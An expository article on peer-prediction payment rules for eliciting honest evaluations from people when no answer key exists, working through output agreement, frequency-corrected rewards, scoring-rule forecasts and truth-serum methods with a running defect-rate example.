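# Peer-prediction payments for honest evaluations, and the effect of reputation-weighted majorities

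## Paying for evaluations that nobody can check

Peer prediction is a family of rules for rewarding people's evaluations, with money, grades or points, when nobody can check them against a known answer. Review sites collect ratings of restaurants, teachers ask students to grade one another's essays, and companies hire people online to label photographs. They want careful, honest evaluations but usually have no answer key. Peer prediction therefore compares each evaluation with other people's evaluations of the same item. The comparison might be with one randomly chosen evaluator, with the majority, or with a majority in which people with a good record count for more. The choice affects what an evaluator gains or loses by telling the truth.

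The name "peer prediction" and the basic model come from *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004), a working paper that *Management Science* published in 2005. Their rule pays an evaluator for how well her report predicts another evaluator's report, not for agreeing with it. *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) proposed asking people for their own answers and their predictions of the group's answers, then rewarding answers that are more common than the group predicted.

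### Flat fees and answer keys

The simplest contract pays a flat fee per evaluation, whatever the evaluator says. Examining an item takes time and attention worth c in money to her, so she nets the fee minus c if she examines it and the whole fee if she clicks at random. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024), a review of more than 25 payment rules, concludes that for any c above zero, effort is irrational for someone who cares only about the pay. Miller and colleagues mention a case from Slashdot, a news site where users earned "karma" points for rating comments. Staff noticed ratings arriving faster than anyone could have read the comments, and called it "vote dumping". A flat fee also gives raters no reason to be honest about a bad verdict, which they may hold back out of kindness or fear of retaliation.

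Real workers are a little better than this, partly because flat fees are seldom fully guaranteed. Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, had 1,000 workers on the online labour market Amazon Mechanical Turk proofread an article with 20 planted spelling errors, for a base fee of 50 cents. Workers who were told that finding a single error would secure the fee found about 1.5 fewer errors than workers without that assurance, who presumably worried that the requester (whoever posts and pays for a task) might reject sloppy work. A one-dollar bonus for finding at least 75% of the errors that other workers had found raised the count by 1.3. An extra dollar for everybody raised it by the same amount, which complicates the case for conditional pay. Ho and colleagues explain this by the same fear of rejection, since workers have more to lose when the payment is bigger.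 In their other experiments, bonuses for quality helped only on tasks where trying harder produces better work.

The natural remedy is to include some questions whose answers the requester already knows, called gold questions, and to pay by performance on those. Sometimes no such questions are available. Miller and colleagues list the reasons: the "quality" of a product may have no objective measure; only the owners may see the measure, as with how often an appliance breaks down; or the truth may arrive too late to motivate anybody. The outcome may also depend on the evaluation itself. For example, a member of an admissions committee who can veto a candidate can always make the outcome agree with a negative rating. Lehmann adds the example of a firm that asks a forecaster to estimate the firm's chance of bankruptcy. The forecaster does best to say zero, since a bankrupt firm will not pay.

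Where answers exist, they can be expensive. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Spot Check Equivalence* that an expert's answer may cost much more than the work of several ordinary evaluators. Gold questions drawn from a small pool also become less useful over time, because workers start to recognise and flag the repeats, as *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) describes. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that a good gold question needs a highly certain answer and must look like the ordinary ones. Such questions are hard to find in the work they study, where annotators say which of two texts they prefer and most questions have no clearly correct answer.

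### Signals, reports and a running example

In the standard model, each item has a hidden state. Suppose the state is either "sound" or "defective", and 10% of items are defective. This base rate is everyone's prior belief that an item is defective. An evaluator who pays the cost c of examining an item receives a signal, her private reading of the item, which is right 80% of the time whichever state the item is in. She then sends a report, which may differ from her signal. Her payment depends on her report and on a reference, which is whatever the requester compares the report with, such as a known answer, a peer's report, or a majority.

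This assumes that two evaluators' errors are independent once the state is fixed, and that everyone knows the 10% and the 80%. It also assumes that evaluators are risk neutral, so they maximise expected pay. For risk-averse evaluators, Miller and colleagues suggest paying in lottery tickets for a fixed prize. Finally, it assumes that evaluators have nothing to gain from the verdict itself, unlike the competitors who judge one another for a prize in the "peer mechanisms" that *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (Olckers and Walsh, 2022) surveys.

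Over 1,000 items, one evaluator's readings come out on average like this:

| | Reads "defective" | Reads "sound" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly defective | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Truly sound | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

So she reads "defective" on 26% of items, although only 10% are. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a prior belief on new evidence, gives her belief about such an item:

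P(defective | reads "defective") = (0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 0.31

After a "sound" reading the probability falls to 0.02 / 0.74, or about 0.03.

Most of the difficulty in this subject arises because an evaluator who reads "defective" still thinks, correctly, that the item is more likely sound, since the probability of a defect is only 0.31. Honest reporting means reporting the signal, so she should still say "defective". The requester needs her signal because it can be combined with others. Two independent "defective" readings raise the probability of a defect to 0.64, and three raise it to about 0.88. If every evaluator instead reported her best guess about the item, all of them would say "sound" every time, and the requester would be paying for reports that contain no information.

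### What a known answer can do and a peer cannot

Even with an answer key, the requester has to set the payments carefully. Suppose she pays one dollar for every correct verdict. An evaluator who has just read "defective" expects 31 cents from saying so and 69 cents from saying "sound", so she will say "sound". Suppose instead that the requester pays five dollars for a correct "defective", one dollar for a correct "sound", and nothing for errors. After a "defective" reading, the evaluator expects about 1.54 dollars from saying "defective" and 69 cents from saying "sound". After a "sound" reading, she expects 97 cents from saying "sound" and about 14 cents from saying "defective". Honest reporting now has the higher expected payment in both cases. Game theorists call it a dominant strategy because this holds whatever the other evaluators do, since their reports don't affect her payment.

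The same payments can also encourage effort. An evaluator earns an average of $1.12 per item by examining items and reporting honestly, and 90 cents by saying "sound" every time without looking. She will therefore do the work if it costs her less than the difference of 22 cents per item. If it costs her 40 cents, the requester can double all the payments, which raises the difference to 44 cents without changing which report pays the most. Adding a constant to every payment doesn't change that either, and it helps if evaluators would otherwise not take part.

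The requester does not have to check everything, either. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, analyse a scheme that compares a report with a trusted evaluation with probability p and otherwise pays a constant. Effort is worthwhile once p times the gain from effort exceeds its cost. In the example, where effort costs 5 cents, p must exceed 5/22, or about 23%. Honesty alone requires less checking. Lehmann observes that any chance of a check above zero is enough for an evaluator who already has her signal. Multiplying the rewards by ten would lower the 23% threshold to 2.3%, but *Deep Bayesian Trust* (2018) notes that either the number of checks grows with the workforce or the payments to the few people checked grow without limit. Severe penalties would also work, but Xu and colleagues note that most real applications cannot let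 pay fall below zero.

When a peer's report replaces the answer key, an evaluator's best report depends on how she expects the peer to behave. If he is honest, his report carries information about the item, and her own signal helps her predict it. A well-chosen payment rule can then make honesty her best choice. If honesty is each evaluator's best choice when all the others are honest, honest reporting is called a truthful equilibrium. Designers want a strict one, in which an evaluator who reports dishonestly while the others are honest expects to earn less. Miller and colleagues point out that honesty is already an equilibrium without payments, but so is every other way of reporting, because evaluators don't care what they report.

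For a single item, a peer-based rule can offer little more than a truthful equilibrium. If honesty were a dominant strategy, it would have to be a best choice even against a peer who reports "sound" every time without looking. Against that peer, an evaluator with a "defective" reading must earn at least as much by reporting "defective" as by reporting "sound", and the reverse must hold for an evaluator with a "sound" reading. Both conditions hold only if the two reports pay the same. By the same argument, the two reports must also pay the same against a peer who always reports "defective". The evaluator's own report then has no effect on her pay, so, as with a flat fee, she has no reason to examine the item. Using a majority as the reference doesn't avoid this problem, since a majority can also report "sound" every time.

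Payments that span several items can get around the argument. *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019), by Yuqing Kong, gives a rule that works with two evaluators and twice as many items as there are possible answers, so four items for "sound" and "defective". *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) explains that "dominant" here means honesty must maximise expected pay whatever the others do, and must pay strictly more than reporting without information if the others are honest. The second condition excludes the flat fee. If a peer always says "sound", honesty pays no more than other strategies. The guarantee assumes that each evaluator treats all the items alike.

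Without such a rule, evaluators in a peer-based scheme may settle into an uninformative equilibrium, in which everybody ignores the signals and nobody gains by changing alone. An answer key doesn't have this weakness. Gao and colleagues therefore asked whether a requester who can check some evaluations should use peer comparisons at all. They proved that, under fairly mild conditions, every general-purpose peer rule that they knew of needs at least as many checks as the scheme with constant pay. This is because the peer rule has to make honesty more attractive than an agreement to do no work, and moving a whole group out of that agreement is harder than motivating one person. They also cite a study in which the constant-pay scheme worked well across three years of a large class, with teaching assistants as the trusted graders.

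Xu and colleagues reject the claim in Gao and colleagues' subtitle, "Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse", citing simulations by Zhang and Schoenebeck. In these, once evaluators were working reasonably hard, peer rules were about as sensitive to changes in effort as checking 20% of the tasks. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because they address different questions. Gao and colleagues calculate how many checks are needed to make honesty the outcome evaluators like best. Xu and colleagues assume that evaluators report what they see, and ask how much money it takes to keep them examining the tasks. Gao and colleagues' result is more relevant to a requester who fears that evaluators will coordinate on doing nothing, while Xu and colleagues' is more relevant if the only worry is that they will slack off a little.

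Anyone who relies on peers has three things to decide. The first is the reference, which can be one random peer or a majority of peers. The second is how much to pay for matches and mismatches, including whether "defective" and "sound" should earn the same. With an answer key, changing the rewards from equal to five-to-one made honesty the dominant strategy under a rule that had discouraged it. The third is whether all votes count equally in the majority or an evaluator's past votes determine the weight of her next one.

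## Paying for agreement with one random peer

A requester can use a peer as the reference by paying for agreement. Two evaluators examine the same item without communicating, and each sends a report. The requester pays each evaluator a fixed sum if the reports match and nothing if they don't. Researchers call this rule output agreement. If more than two people evaluate the item, the requester picks each evaluator's reference at random from the others. *Learning to Incentivize* (2016) describes output agreement as the simplest kind of peer-based payment and one that requesters often use in practice.

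The best-known example is the ESP Game, which Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish presented in 2004. Two online players see the same picture, type words that describe it, and score points when both type the same word. Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, credit the game with labels for more than 100 million images. One weakness they point out is that a player who recognises a woodcock may type "bird", because her partner might not know the species.

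### When equal rewards favour honesty

Suppose two evaluators each earn one dollar if their reports match, whichever answer they agree on. An evaluator's expected payment, in dollars, is then the probability that her peer sends the same report. Assume the peer is honest, and let q be the probability, given what she has seen, that he says "defective". She expects to earn q by saying "defective" and 1 − q by saying "sound", so "defective" pays better whenever q is above one half.

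She therefore does best to report honestly if q is above one half after a "defective" reading and below one half after a "sound" reading, meaning that her peer is more likely than not to report the same thing she saw. Larger rewards don't change this condition, nor does a penalty for mismatches that is the same for both answers.

To find q, start from p, her belief that the item is defective. An honest peer says "defective" about 80% of defective items and 20% of sound ones, so

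q = 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p

If half of all items were defective, p would be 0.8 and q 0.68 after a "defective" reading, and p would be 0.2 and q 0.32 after a "sound" reading. With either reading, she would earn 68 cents on average by reporting it honestly and 32 cents by misreporting it, so honest reporting would be a strict truthful equilibrium.

### What happens when defects are rare

At the 10% base rate, p is only 0.31 after a "defective" reading, which makes q 0.385. After a "sound" reading, q is 0.216.

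| Base rate of defects | Her reading | Probability that an honest peer says "defective" | Report that pays best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | "defective" | 0.68 | "defective" |
| 50% | "sound" | 0.32 | "sound" |
| 10% | "defective" | 0.385 | "sound" |
| 10% | "sound" | 0.216 | "sound" |

An evaluator who has seen a defect now expects 61.5 cents for hiding it and 38.5 cents for reporting it. Her peer faces the same choice. If he hides defects too, a "defective" report from her can't match his, and both may as well report "sound" without looking.

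An honest evaluator flags 80% of the defective items, but one who maximises her pay flags none, so the requester loses the findings she commissioned the evaluations to get. The requester can't detect this from the rate of agreement, because two honest evaluators agree on 68% of items, while two who always say "sound" agree on all of them. She also pays the second pair more. Miller and colleagues describe the same problem on eBay. A buyer who has a bad experience with a seller of excellent reputation still expects the next buyer to be satisfied, so she will keep quiet about it if her reward depends on agreement.

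This happens even though a "defective" reading raises the probability that her peer says "defective" from 26% to 38.5%. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) calls such signals positively correlated, and notes that someone may still expect to be in the minority after seeing her own signal. With equal rewards, her best report depends only on whether the probability exceeds one half, not on how far it has risen.

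In the running example, q is above one half exactly when p is. Paying for agreement with an honest peer therefore favours the same report as paying one dollar for each correct verdict, so the evaluator again says "sound". Honesty earns the higher expected payment only if the base rate of defects is higher than the evaluators' error rate. Evaluators who are right 80% of the time will report defects honestly only if more than 20% of items are defective. If 10% are defective, they need to be right more than 90% of the time, and if 1% are, more than 99%.

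The link between p and q is weaker when errors are more common in one direction. In a numerical example from Miller and colleagues, half of all products are high quality. A high-quality product makes a good impression on 85% of raters, and a low-quality one on 45%. A rater with a bad impression can be 79% sure that the product is low quality. But since nearly half of raters like even low-quality products, she sees only a 46% chance that her peer also had a bad impression. With equal rewards, she would therefore report a good impression, even though she believes the product is probably low quality.

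*Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2009) gives an example in which 80% of plumbers are good. Good plumbers satisfy 90% of their customers, and bad ones satisfy 15%. A satisfied customer expects another customer to be satisfied with probability 0.87, and a dissatisfied customer expects another to be dissatisfied with probability 0.61. Both figures are above one half, so equal rewards would support honesty, even though bad experiences are rarer than in the previous example (25% against 35%). Rarity alone doesn't determine whether equal rewards work. Bad experiences are much better evidence here because good and bad plumbers differ more in how often they satisfy customers.

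With three or more possible answers, the condition is slightly weaker, because an evaluator's own signal must be the most likely report from her peer but its probability need not exceed one half. Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic (2017), in *Peer Truth Serum*, call such beliefs "self-dominating" and prove that output agreement then has a truthful equilibrium. The requester doesn't need to know the evaluators' prior beliefs, and those beliefs can differ. The condition is reasonable for two people who measure the temperature at the same place and time, but much less so for a disappointed buyer of a popular product, who may conclude that she got a bad sample.

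### Common knowledge and private knowledge

Waggoner and Chen ask what a requester can count on if she knows nothing about how the evaluators' information is related. Their answer uses common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge between two people if both know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on without end. Suppose two evaluators label a picture of a dachshund. Both can recognise a dog, but only one can tell a dachshund from other dogs. It can then be common knowledge between them that the picture shows a dog, but not that it shows a dachshund.

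They prove that output agreement always has a strict equilibrium in which both players give the correct answer according to their common knowledge. Both players use the same facts, so their reports always match, and a player who changes her report earns less.

They also prove that no other payment rule can guarantee a more informative strict equilibrium without some assumption about the players' information. If a well-informed evaluator's peers have learned nothing about the item, their reports are unrelated to what she sees, just like those of a peer who always says "sound", so honesty can't be strictly better for her.

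Faltings and colleagues reach a similar limit by a different argument, which the running example can illustrate. One evaluator thinks that 10% of items are defective and reads "defective". Another thinks that 64% are defective and reads "sound". Both now believe that the item is defective with probability 0.31, so they expect the same behaviour from an honest peer. A payment rule that ignores their prior beliefs must therefore make the same report best for both, which means that one of them does best by misreporting her signal.

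In the running example, any combination of readings can occur on any item, so neither evaluator's reading is common knowledge. The evaluators' only common knowledge is the background facts, such as the 10% base rate, and the best verdict based on those facts alone is "sound" for every item.

Output agreement can elicit more than this guarantee promises. When half of the items are defective, the honest equilibrium reveals both evaluators' private readings. Some later accounts therefore go too far by treating the guarantee as an upper limit. Lehmann writes that common knowledge is the best one can hope for from output agreement, unless respondents are biased in a particular way, and *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) also describes the rule as eliciting only common knowledge. The limit applies to a requester who can't rule out a case like the one with 10% defects.

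Evaluators may not even settle on the answer that common knowledge supports. Waggoner and Chen show this with abstract symbols, which I replace with verdicts here. Suppose 40% of items are sound, 35% have a minor defect and 25% have a serious one. Anna can tell sound items from defective ones, but not how serious a defect is. Ben notices only serious defects. The requester asks both for the more likely verdict and pays each a dollar if they match.

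When Ben notices nothing, the item is sound with probability 0.53, so he honestly says "sound". If Anna sees a defect, there is a 58% chance that it is minor, in which case Ben will say "sound", so she says "sound" too. She therefore says "sound" about every item, and Ben's best reply is to do the same. When a defect is serious, both know that the item is defective but call it sound. Common knowledge alone would have favoured "defective", since 60% of the items are. The outcome is better when the requester asks for an average, such as the expected number of cells in a microscope image. With a suitable reward, the same back-and-forth reasoning leads to the answer that common knowledge supports.

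Lehmann's exception is the false-consensus effect, the tendency to overestimate how many other people share one's view, which could make evaluators more honest. In the running example, an evaluator who saw a defect would report it if she gave more than about 19% weight to the idea that her peer sees whatever she sees. Carvalho, Dimitrov and Larson (2017), in *Inducing honest reporting of private information in the presence of social projection*, tested agreement pay in a content-analysis task on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They found some evidence that it produced more accurate answers than pay with no direct incentive for honesty. But better average accuracy doesn't rule out the loss of rare findings. In the running example, an evaluator who always says "sound" is right 90% of the time, while an honest one is right 80% of the time.

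### What a random choice of peer changes

Two friends who knew that they would be each other's reference could agree to say "sound" about everything and collect a dollar per item. Drawing each reference at random makes this deal much less attractive. Suppose 20 people evaluate every item, half of the items are defective, and everyone except the two friends is honest. Each friend is the other's reference on only about one item in 19. On the rest, her reference is an honest peer, who says "sound" half the time. She earns about 53 cents per item on average, instead of the 68 cents she would earn if both friends were honest. The ESP Game pairs its players at random to prevent such deals. Miller and colleagues suggest that the requester choose the reference only after all the reports are in.

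Drawing the peer at random protects against small groups of colluding evaluators. If a share x of an evaluator's possible peers say "sound" regardless of what they see, the probability that her "defective" report matches her peer's falls from 0.68 to 0.68(1 − x). Once x exceeds about 26%, this probability is below one half and she does better by saying "sound" too. If all the evaluators have agreed to say "sound", the random draw gives no protection.

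With a single random peer, pay depends heavily on luck. An honest evaluator sometimes loses her dollar because her peer misread the item. When half of the items are defective, her pay per item averages 68 cents, with a standard deviation of 47 cents. Over ten items, someone who tosses a coin for every verdict has about a one in seven chance of earning more than an honest evaluator.

Miller and colleagues suggest comparing a report with each of several peers' reports and paying the average score, which differs from comparing it with the majority's verdict. With five peers, the standard deviation in the example falls to 30 cents. Adding more peers can lower it to 24 cents but no further, because the evaluator will sometimes misread the item and disagree with most of them. Averaging doesn't change the expected payment for each report, so with 10% of items defective she would still earn more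 on average by saying "sound".

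## Correcting payments for how common each answer is

Equal rewards lead evaluators to hide rare defects. The requester can offset this by paying more for a match on "defective" than for a match on "sound". But if the difference is too large, evaluators will call everything defective.

### The reporting threshold

Suppose the requester pays R_D for a "defective" report that matches the peer's and R_S for a matching "sound" report. She deducts L_D for a "defective" report that doesn't match and L_S for a "sound" report that doesn't. If the peer says "defective" with probability q, an evaluator expects

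- from saying "defective": q × R_D − (1 − q) × L_D
- from saying "sound": (1 − q) × R_S − q × L_S

"Defective" pays better whenever q is above

t = (R_S + L_D) / (R_D + R_S + L_D + L_S)

This number t is the reporting threshold. The numerator is what she gains by choosing "sound" over "defective" when the peer says "sound", since she collects one reward and avoids one penalty. If the two rewards are equal, and so are the two penalties, t is one half, as in plain output agreement.

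In the running example, if the peer is honest, q is 0.385 after a "defective" reading and 0.216 after a "sound" one. Honesty is therefore a strict equilibrium exactly when t is between these two numbers. Without penalties, this requires a match on "defective" to pay between 1.6 and about 3.6 times as much as a match on "sound".

The five-to-one rewards are outside this range because they put the threshold at 1/6, or about 0.167. That threshold worked with an answer key because an evaluator with a "sound" reading thought a defect only 3% likely. But her peer has a 21.6% chance of saying "defective", mostly because he might misread a sound item. She now expects $1.08 from saying "defective" and $0.78 from saying "sound", so she flags the item whatever she has seen.

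A safe place for the threshold is the reference's own base rate, meaning how often the peer says "defective" over all items. Here that is 26%. Before she examines an item, an evaluator expects her peer to say "defective" with probability 0.26, and this must equal the average of what she will expect after each reading, weighted by how often each reading occurs:

0.26 × 0.385 + 0.74 × 0.216 = 0.26

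The base rate is an average of the two probabilities of a "defective" reference report, one for each reading the evaluator might get, so it lies between them. If the two evaluators' readings are positively correlated, the probability is higher after a "defective" reading, and a threshold at the base rate makes honest reporting pay more after either reading. This holds for any defect rate and any accuracy. But the requester must use the frequency of "defective" reports, because the frequency of defects, 0.10, would be too low a threshold. If the reference were a majority, she would need the majority's base rate instead.

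In *A Geometric Method to Construct Minimal Peer Prediction Mechanisms*, Frongillo and Witkowski prove that every rule that collects only reports divides an evaluator's possible beliefs about her peer into regions, one for each answer. With two answers, the border between the regions is a single threshold. Two rules with the same threshold can differ only in their scale and in amounts that depend on the peer's report alone, which the evaluator can't influence. The requester's only real decision about honesty is therefore where to put the threshold. The known rules differ in how they find it and in what the requester has to know.

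### Turning a report into a forecast

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser build their rule on proper scoring rules, a tool from weather forecasting. A proper scoring rule pays for a probability forecast once the outcome is known, so that the forecaster expects to earn the most by reporting her true belief. The rule is strictly proper if she expects to earn less from every other forecast. The quadratic score, for example, is twice the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome, minus the sum of the squares of all the forecast probabilities.

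The evaluator doesn't have to produce a forecast herself. She says "defective" or "sound", and the requester works out what someone with that reading should expect the peer to say. A "defective" report becomes a forecast that he will say "defective" with probability 0.385, and a "sound" report becomes a forecast of 0.216. The requester then scores the forecast against the peer's actual report. With the quadratic score, the payments are:

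| Her report | Peer says "defective" | Peer says "sound" |
|---|---|---|
| "Defective" | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| "Sound" | −0.23 | 0.91 |

After a "defective" reading, she expects 0.527 if she reports honestly and 0.470 if she says "sound". After a "sound" reading, she expects 0.661 if she reports honestly and 0.604 if she says "defective". Honesty earns her about 0.057 more in both cases because the two forecasts are 0.168 apart, and under this score a wrong forecast loses twice the squared distance between it and her true belief.

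In the table, a "defective" report earns more when the peer disagrees, because even an evaluator who has seen a defect expects her peer to say "sound". The requester can make the payments look more familiar by adding 23 cents whenever the peer says "defective" and subtracting 70 cents whenever he says "sound". The evaluator then earns 47 cents if both say "defective", 20 cents if both say "sound" and nothing if they differ. Her incentives don't change. Reporting "defective" still earns her more on average if the probability that her peer says "defective" is above 0.30.

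Miller and colleagues illustrate the rule with the logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. In their product example, the rater who would hide her bad impression under equal rewards now expects a payment of −0.69 if she reports it and −0.75 if she doesn't. Adding a constant to every payment would make them positive. The score's penalties grow without limit as the forecast probability of the actual outcome approaches zero, which is a drawback if evaluators can't pay large fines.

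Even when honest reports earn the most, the extra payment may not cover the cost of examining the item. In the running example, someone who doesn't look at the item earns the most by reporting "sound", but she loses 5.7 cents on each of the 26% of items she would have judged "defective". Examining an item therefore earns her only about 1.5 cents more on average. If it costs her 5 cents, the requester has to multiply all the payments by at least 3.4. Miller and colleagues prove that a large enough multiplier always exists, provided the other evaluators examine their items and report honestly.

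To use this rule, the requester must know both the 10% and the 80% so that she can compute the forecasts. The evaluators must hold the same beliefs and trust her to do the calculation. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) contrasts this rule with "detail-free" rules, which don't require prior knowledge of how signals are correlated.

Payments can still support honesty when the requester's model of evaluators' beliefs is slightly wrong. Frongillo and Witkowski show that the quadratic score tolerates larger errors in this model than any other report-only rule, because it puts the threshold midway between the two posteriors. In the running example, payments designed for a 10% defect rate would still support honesty if evaluators believed the rate was anywhere from about 5% to 45%. Errors about accuracy are more dangerous. If evaluators are right only 70% of the time, they wrongly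 flag 30% of sound items. An evaluator who reads "sound" then sees a 32% chance that an honest peer says "defective". That is above the 30% threshold, so she says "defective" despite having read "sound".

A requester who tries to pay as little as possible has even less room for error. In *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design*, Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025) give an example with equal numbers of cat and tiger pictures. Examining a picture costs a labeller 0.1, and the requester thinks that labellers are right 90% of the time. The lowest payments that make labellers examine the pictures are 5/32 for agreement and −5/32 for disagreement, which earn an honest labeller exactly 0.1 on average. If labellers are right only 80% of the time, they earn about 0.056 on average and have no reason to take part. Paying 1 and −1 instead costs the requester more, but it works for any accuracy above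 about 66%.

Miller and colleagues suggest using past ratings to estimate what the requester needs to know. Witkowski and Parkes, in *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior*, object that this is circular. If people rated honestly without a payment rule, there was no problem to solve, and if they didn't, their ratings are the wrong data to learn from.

Han and colleagues avoid this circularity by starting with items whose true answers the requester can obtain. At first, she pays labellers according to those answers and uses the resulting honest reports to estimate how labellers' readings are related. She then switches to peer-based payments with a safety margin, which she narrows as reports accumulate. With high probability, honesty remains an equilibrium throughout, and the total overpayment grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the overpayment per item shrinks towards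 zero. The proof assumes that labellers care only about their pay in the current round, so the guarantee doesn't cover labellers who look further ahead and might misreport now to shift the estimates that set their later payments.

Even a good estimate can miss things an evaluator knows. Miller and colleagues describe an economist on a panel with computer scientists. She knows some computer science and can tell which proposals the computer scientists will like. If she can report only her own opinion of a proposal, she may distort it so that the forecast computed from it comes closer to the ratings she expects from them. Miller and colleagues suggest asking each panel member to rate the proposal separately from the perspective of each discipline.

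### Paying more for rarer answers

The Peer Truth Serum of Faltings and colleagues requires much less knowledge. The requester publishes the frequency of each answer in past reports and pays for a match in inverse proportion to that frequency. If 26% of reports say "defective", a match on "defective" pays 1/0.26, or $3.85, and a match on "sound" pays 1/0.74, or $1.35. A mismatch pays nothing. The threshold is the published frequency, 0.26.

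An evaluator whose reading is "defective" expects $1.48 if she reports it honestly and $0.83 if she says "sound". If her reading is "sound", she expects $1.06 for reporting it honestly and $0.83 for saying "defective". An evaluator who hasn't looked expects $1.00 whichever answer she gives, so the requester can subtract $1.00 from every payment so that uninformed evaluators earn nothing on average.

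An honest evaluator earns about $1.17 per item, which makes an examination worth 17 cents. If the requester scaled up the quadratic payments until a match on "defective" also paid $3.85, an examination would be worth 12 cents. The threshold of 0.30 leaves more room for error where the margin is smallest, while 0.26 gives evaluators a stronger reason to examine the item.

The requester doesn't need to know how accurate evaluators are, and evaluators may disagree about how informative a reading is. But evaluators must share a prior belief close to the published frequencies and update it in what Faltings and colleagues call a self-predicting way. In this kind of update, a reading raises the probability that a peer gives the same answer by a larger factor than it raises the probability of any other answer. With two possible answers, a positive correlation between the reading and the peer's answer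 is enough to meet this condition.

With three possible answers, the Peer Truth Serum may favour an answer other than the one the evaluator saw. Frongillo and Witkowski consider answers with frequencies of 1%, 4% and 95%, and an evaluator who now believes that her peer will give them with probabilities of 2%, 1% and 97%. The Peer Truth Serum favours the first answer because its probability has doubled. But she might well have seen the third, since the chance that her peer gives one of the other two has fallen from 5% to 3%. Frongillo and Witkowski construct a different rule for evaluators who update in this way, though no rule suits every way of updating.

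The published frequencies don't have to be exact. Faltings and colleagues' general result guarantees a truthful equilibrium in the running example if each frequency is within about 12% of its true value. With only two answers, any published frequency of "defective" between 0.216 and 0.385 is enough.

Before any reports arrive, the requester may have to start with a made-up tally, such as 50 "defective" and 50 "sound". A match on either answer then pays the same, and evaluators do best to say "sound" about everything. Each such report lowers the published frequency of "defective". After just over 30 of them, the frequency falls below 0.385 and honesty becomes an equilibrium. Faltings and colleagues call these misreports "helpful" because they bring the tally closer to the truth. That is good enough for a requester who wants to know an overall frequency, but one who wants a verdict on each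 item learns nothing from those reports.

Evaluators can also push an accurate tally in the wrong direction. Suppose the published frequency is a correct 26%, but evaluators all believe that half of the items are defective. After a "sound" reading, they expect a peer to say "defective" with probability 0.32, which is higher than the published frequency, so they report "defective" and the tally rises above the correct figure. Faltings and colleagues prove that no rule that collects only reports can prevent this unless it restricts what evaluators may believe beforehand. The correction also doesn't remove uninformative equilibria, such as the one in which everybody always says "defective".

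### Asking evaluators what others will say

Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum doesn't require the requester to know any frequencies, because each evaluator also predicts what share of the others will say "defective". She earns one score for the accuracy of her prediction and another for her verdict. The verdict score is the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's actual share to its average predicted share, so it rewards answers that are more common than predicted.

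In a large group of honest evaluators, those who read "defective" predict that 38.5% of the group will answer "defective", and the rest predict 21.6%. The serum uses a geometric average of these predictions.

| Item | Actual share of "defective" | Average prediction | Score for "defective" | Score for "sound" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 80% | 34% | 0.85 | −1.17 |
| Sound | 20% | 24% | −0.19 | 0.07 |

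An evaluator whose reading is "defective" still thinks the item is probably sound, and if it is, she will lose a little by saying "defective". But if it is defective, many more people will say so than the group predicted, and she will gain a lot. Overall, she expects to gain 0.13 by answering honestly and to lose 0.31 by saying "sound". After a "sound" reading, she expects to gain 0.04 by answering honestly and to lose 0.16 by saying "defective".

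The method needs a large group, and the required size depends on beliefs that the requester doesn't know. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) gives an example with three evaluators, in which an evaluator with a good impression expects another to have one with probability 0.764. But each comparison bases the "actual share" on only one other report, and an adjustment that prevents shares of zero also caps it at two thirds. Good impressions can therefore never appear more common than predicted. The evaluator expects a total score of −0.45 if she is honest and 0.30 if she lies about her impression. The method can also impose an unlimited penalty for a prediction of exactly 0% or 100%.

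Their robust version works for any group of three or more. It collects the same two answers from everyone and scores predictions with the quadratic rule. To score Anna's verdict, the requester takes Ben's prediction and moves it up if Anna said "defective" or down by the same amount if she said "sound". The requester then scores the adjusted number as a forecast of Carla's verdict. The prediction moves by Ben's predicted probability or one minus it, whichever is smaller, so the result stays between 0 and 1.

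Suppose Ben read "sound" and predicted 0.216. Anna raises this to 0.432 by saying "defective" or lowers it to 0 by saying "sound". If she read "defective" and knew Ben's reading, the two readings would cancel out and she would expect Carla to say "defective" with probability 0.26. That is closer to 0.432 than to 0, so she does best to say "defective". If she also read "sound", she would expect 0.204, which is slightly closer to 0, so she does best to say "sound". When Ben reads "defective" and predicts 0.385, honesty is again her best choice after either reading, so she doesn't need to know what Ben read.

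Ben's prediction serves as the threshold here. It is the midpoint between the two adjusted forecasts, and Witkowski and Parkes prove that, given Ben's reading, it always lies between what Anna would believe after a "defective" reading and what she would believe after a "sound" one. Payments stay between 0 and 2 before any scaling, so nobody owes the requester money.

This version handles only two possible answers, and it still requires the evaluators to share a prior. If Anna thinks that 10% of items are defective but knows that Ben thinks half are, she expects him to put the chance that Carla reads "defective" at 0.68 if he reads "defective" himself and at 0.32 if he reads "sound". If Anna has read "defective", she would put that chance at 0.584 in the first case and 0.26 in the second. Her estimate is below Ben's in both cases, so she reports "sound".

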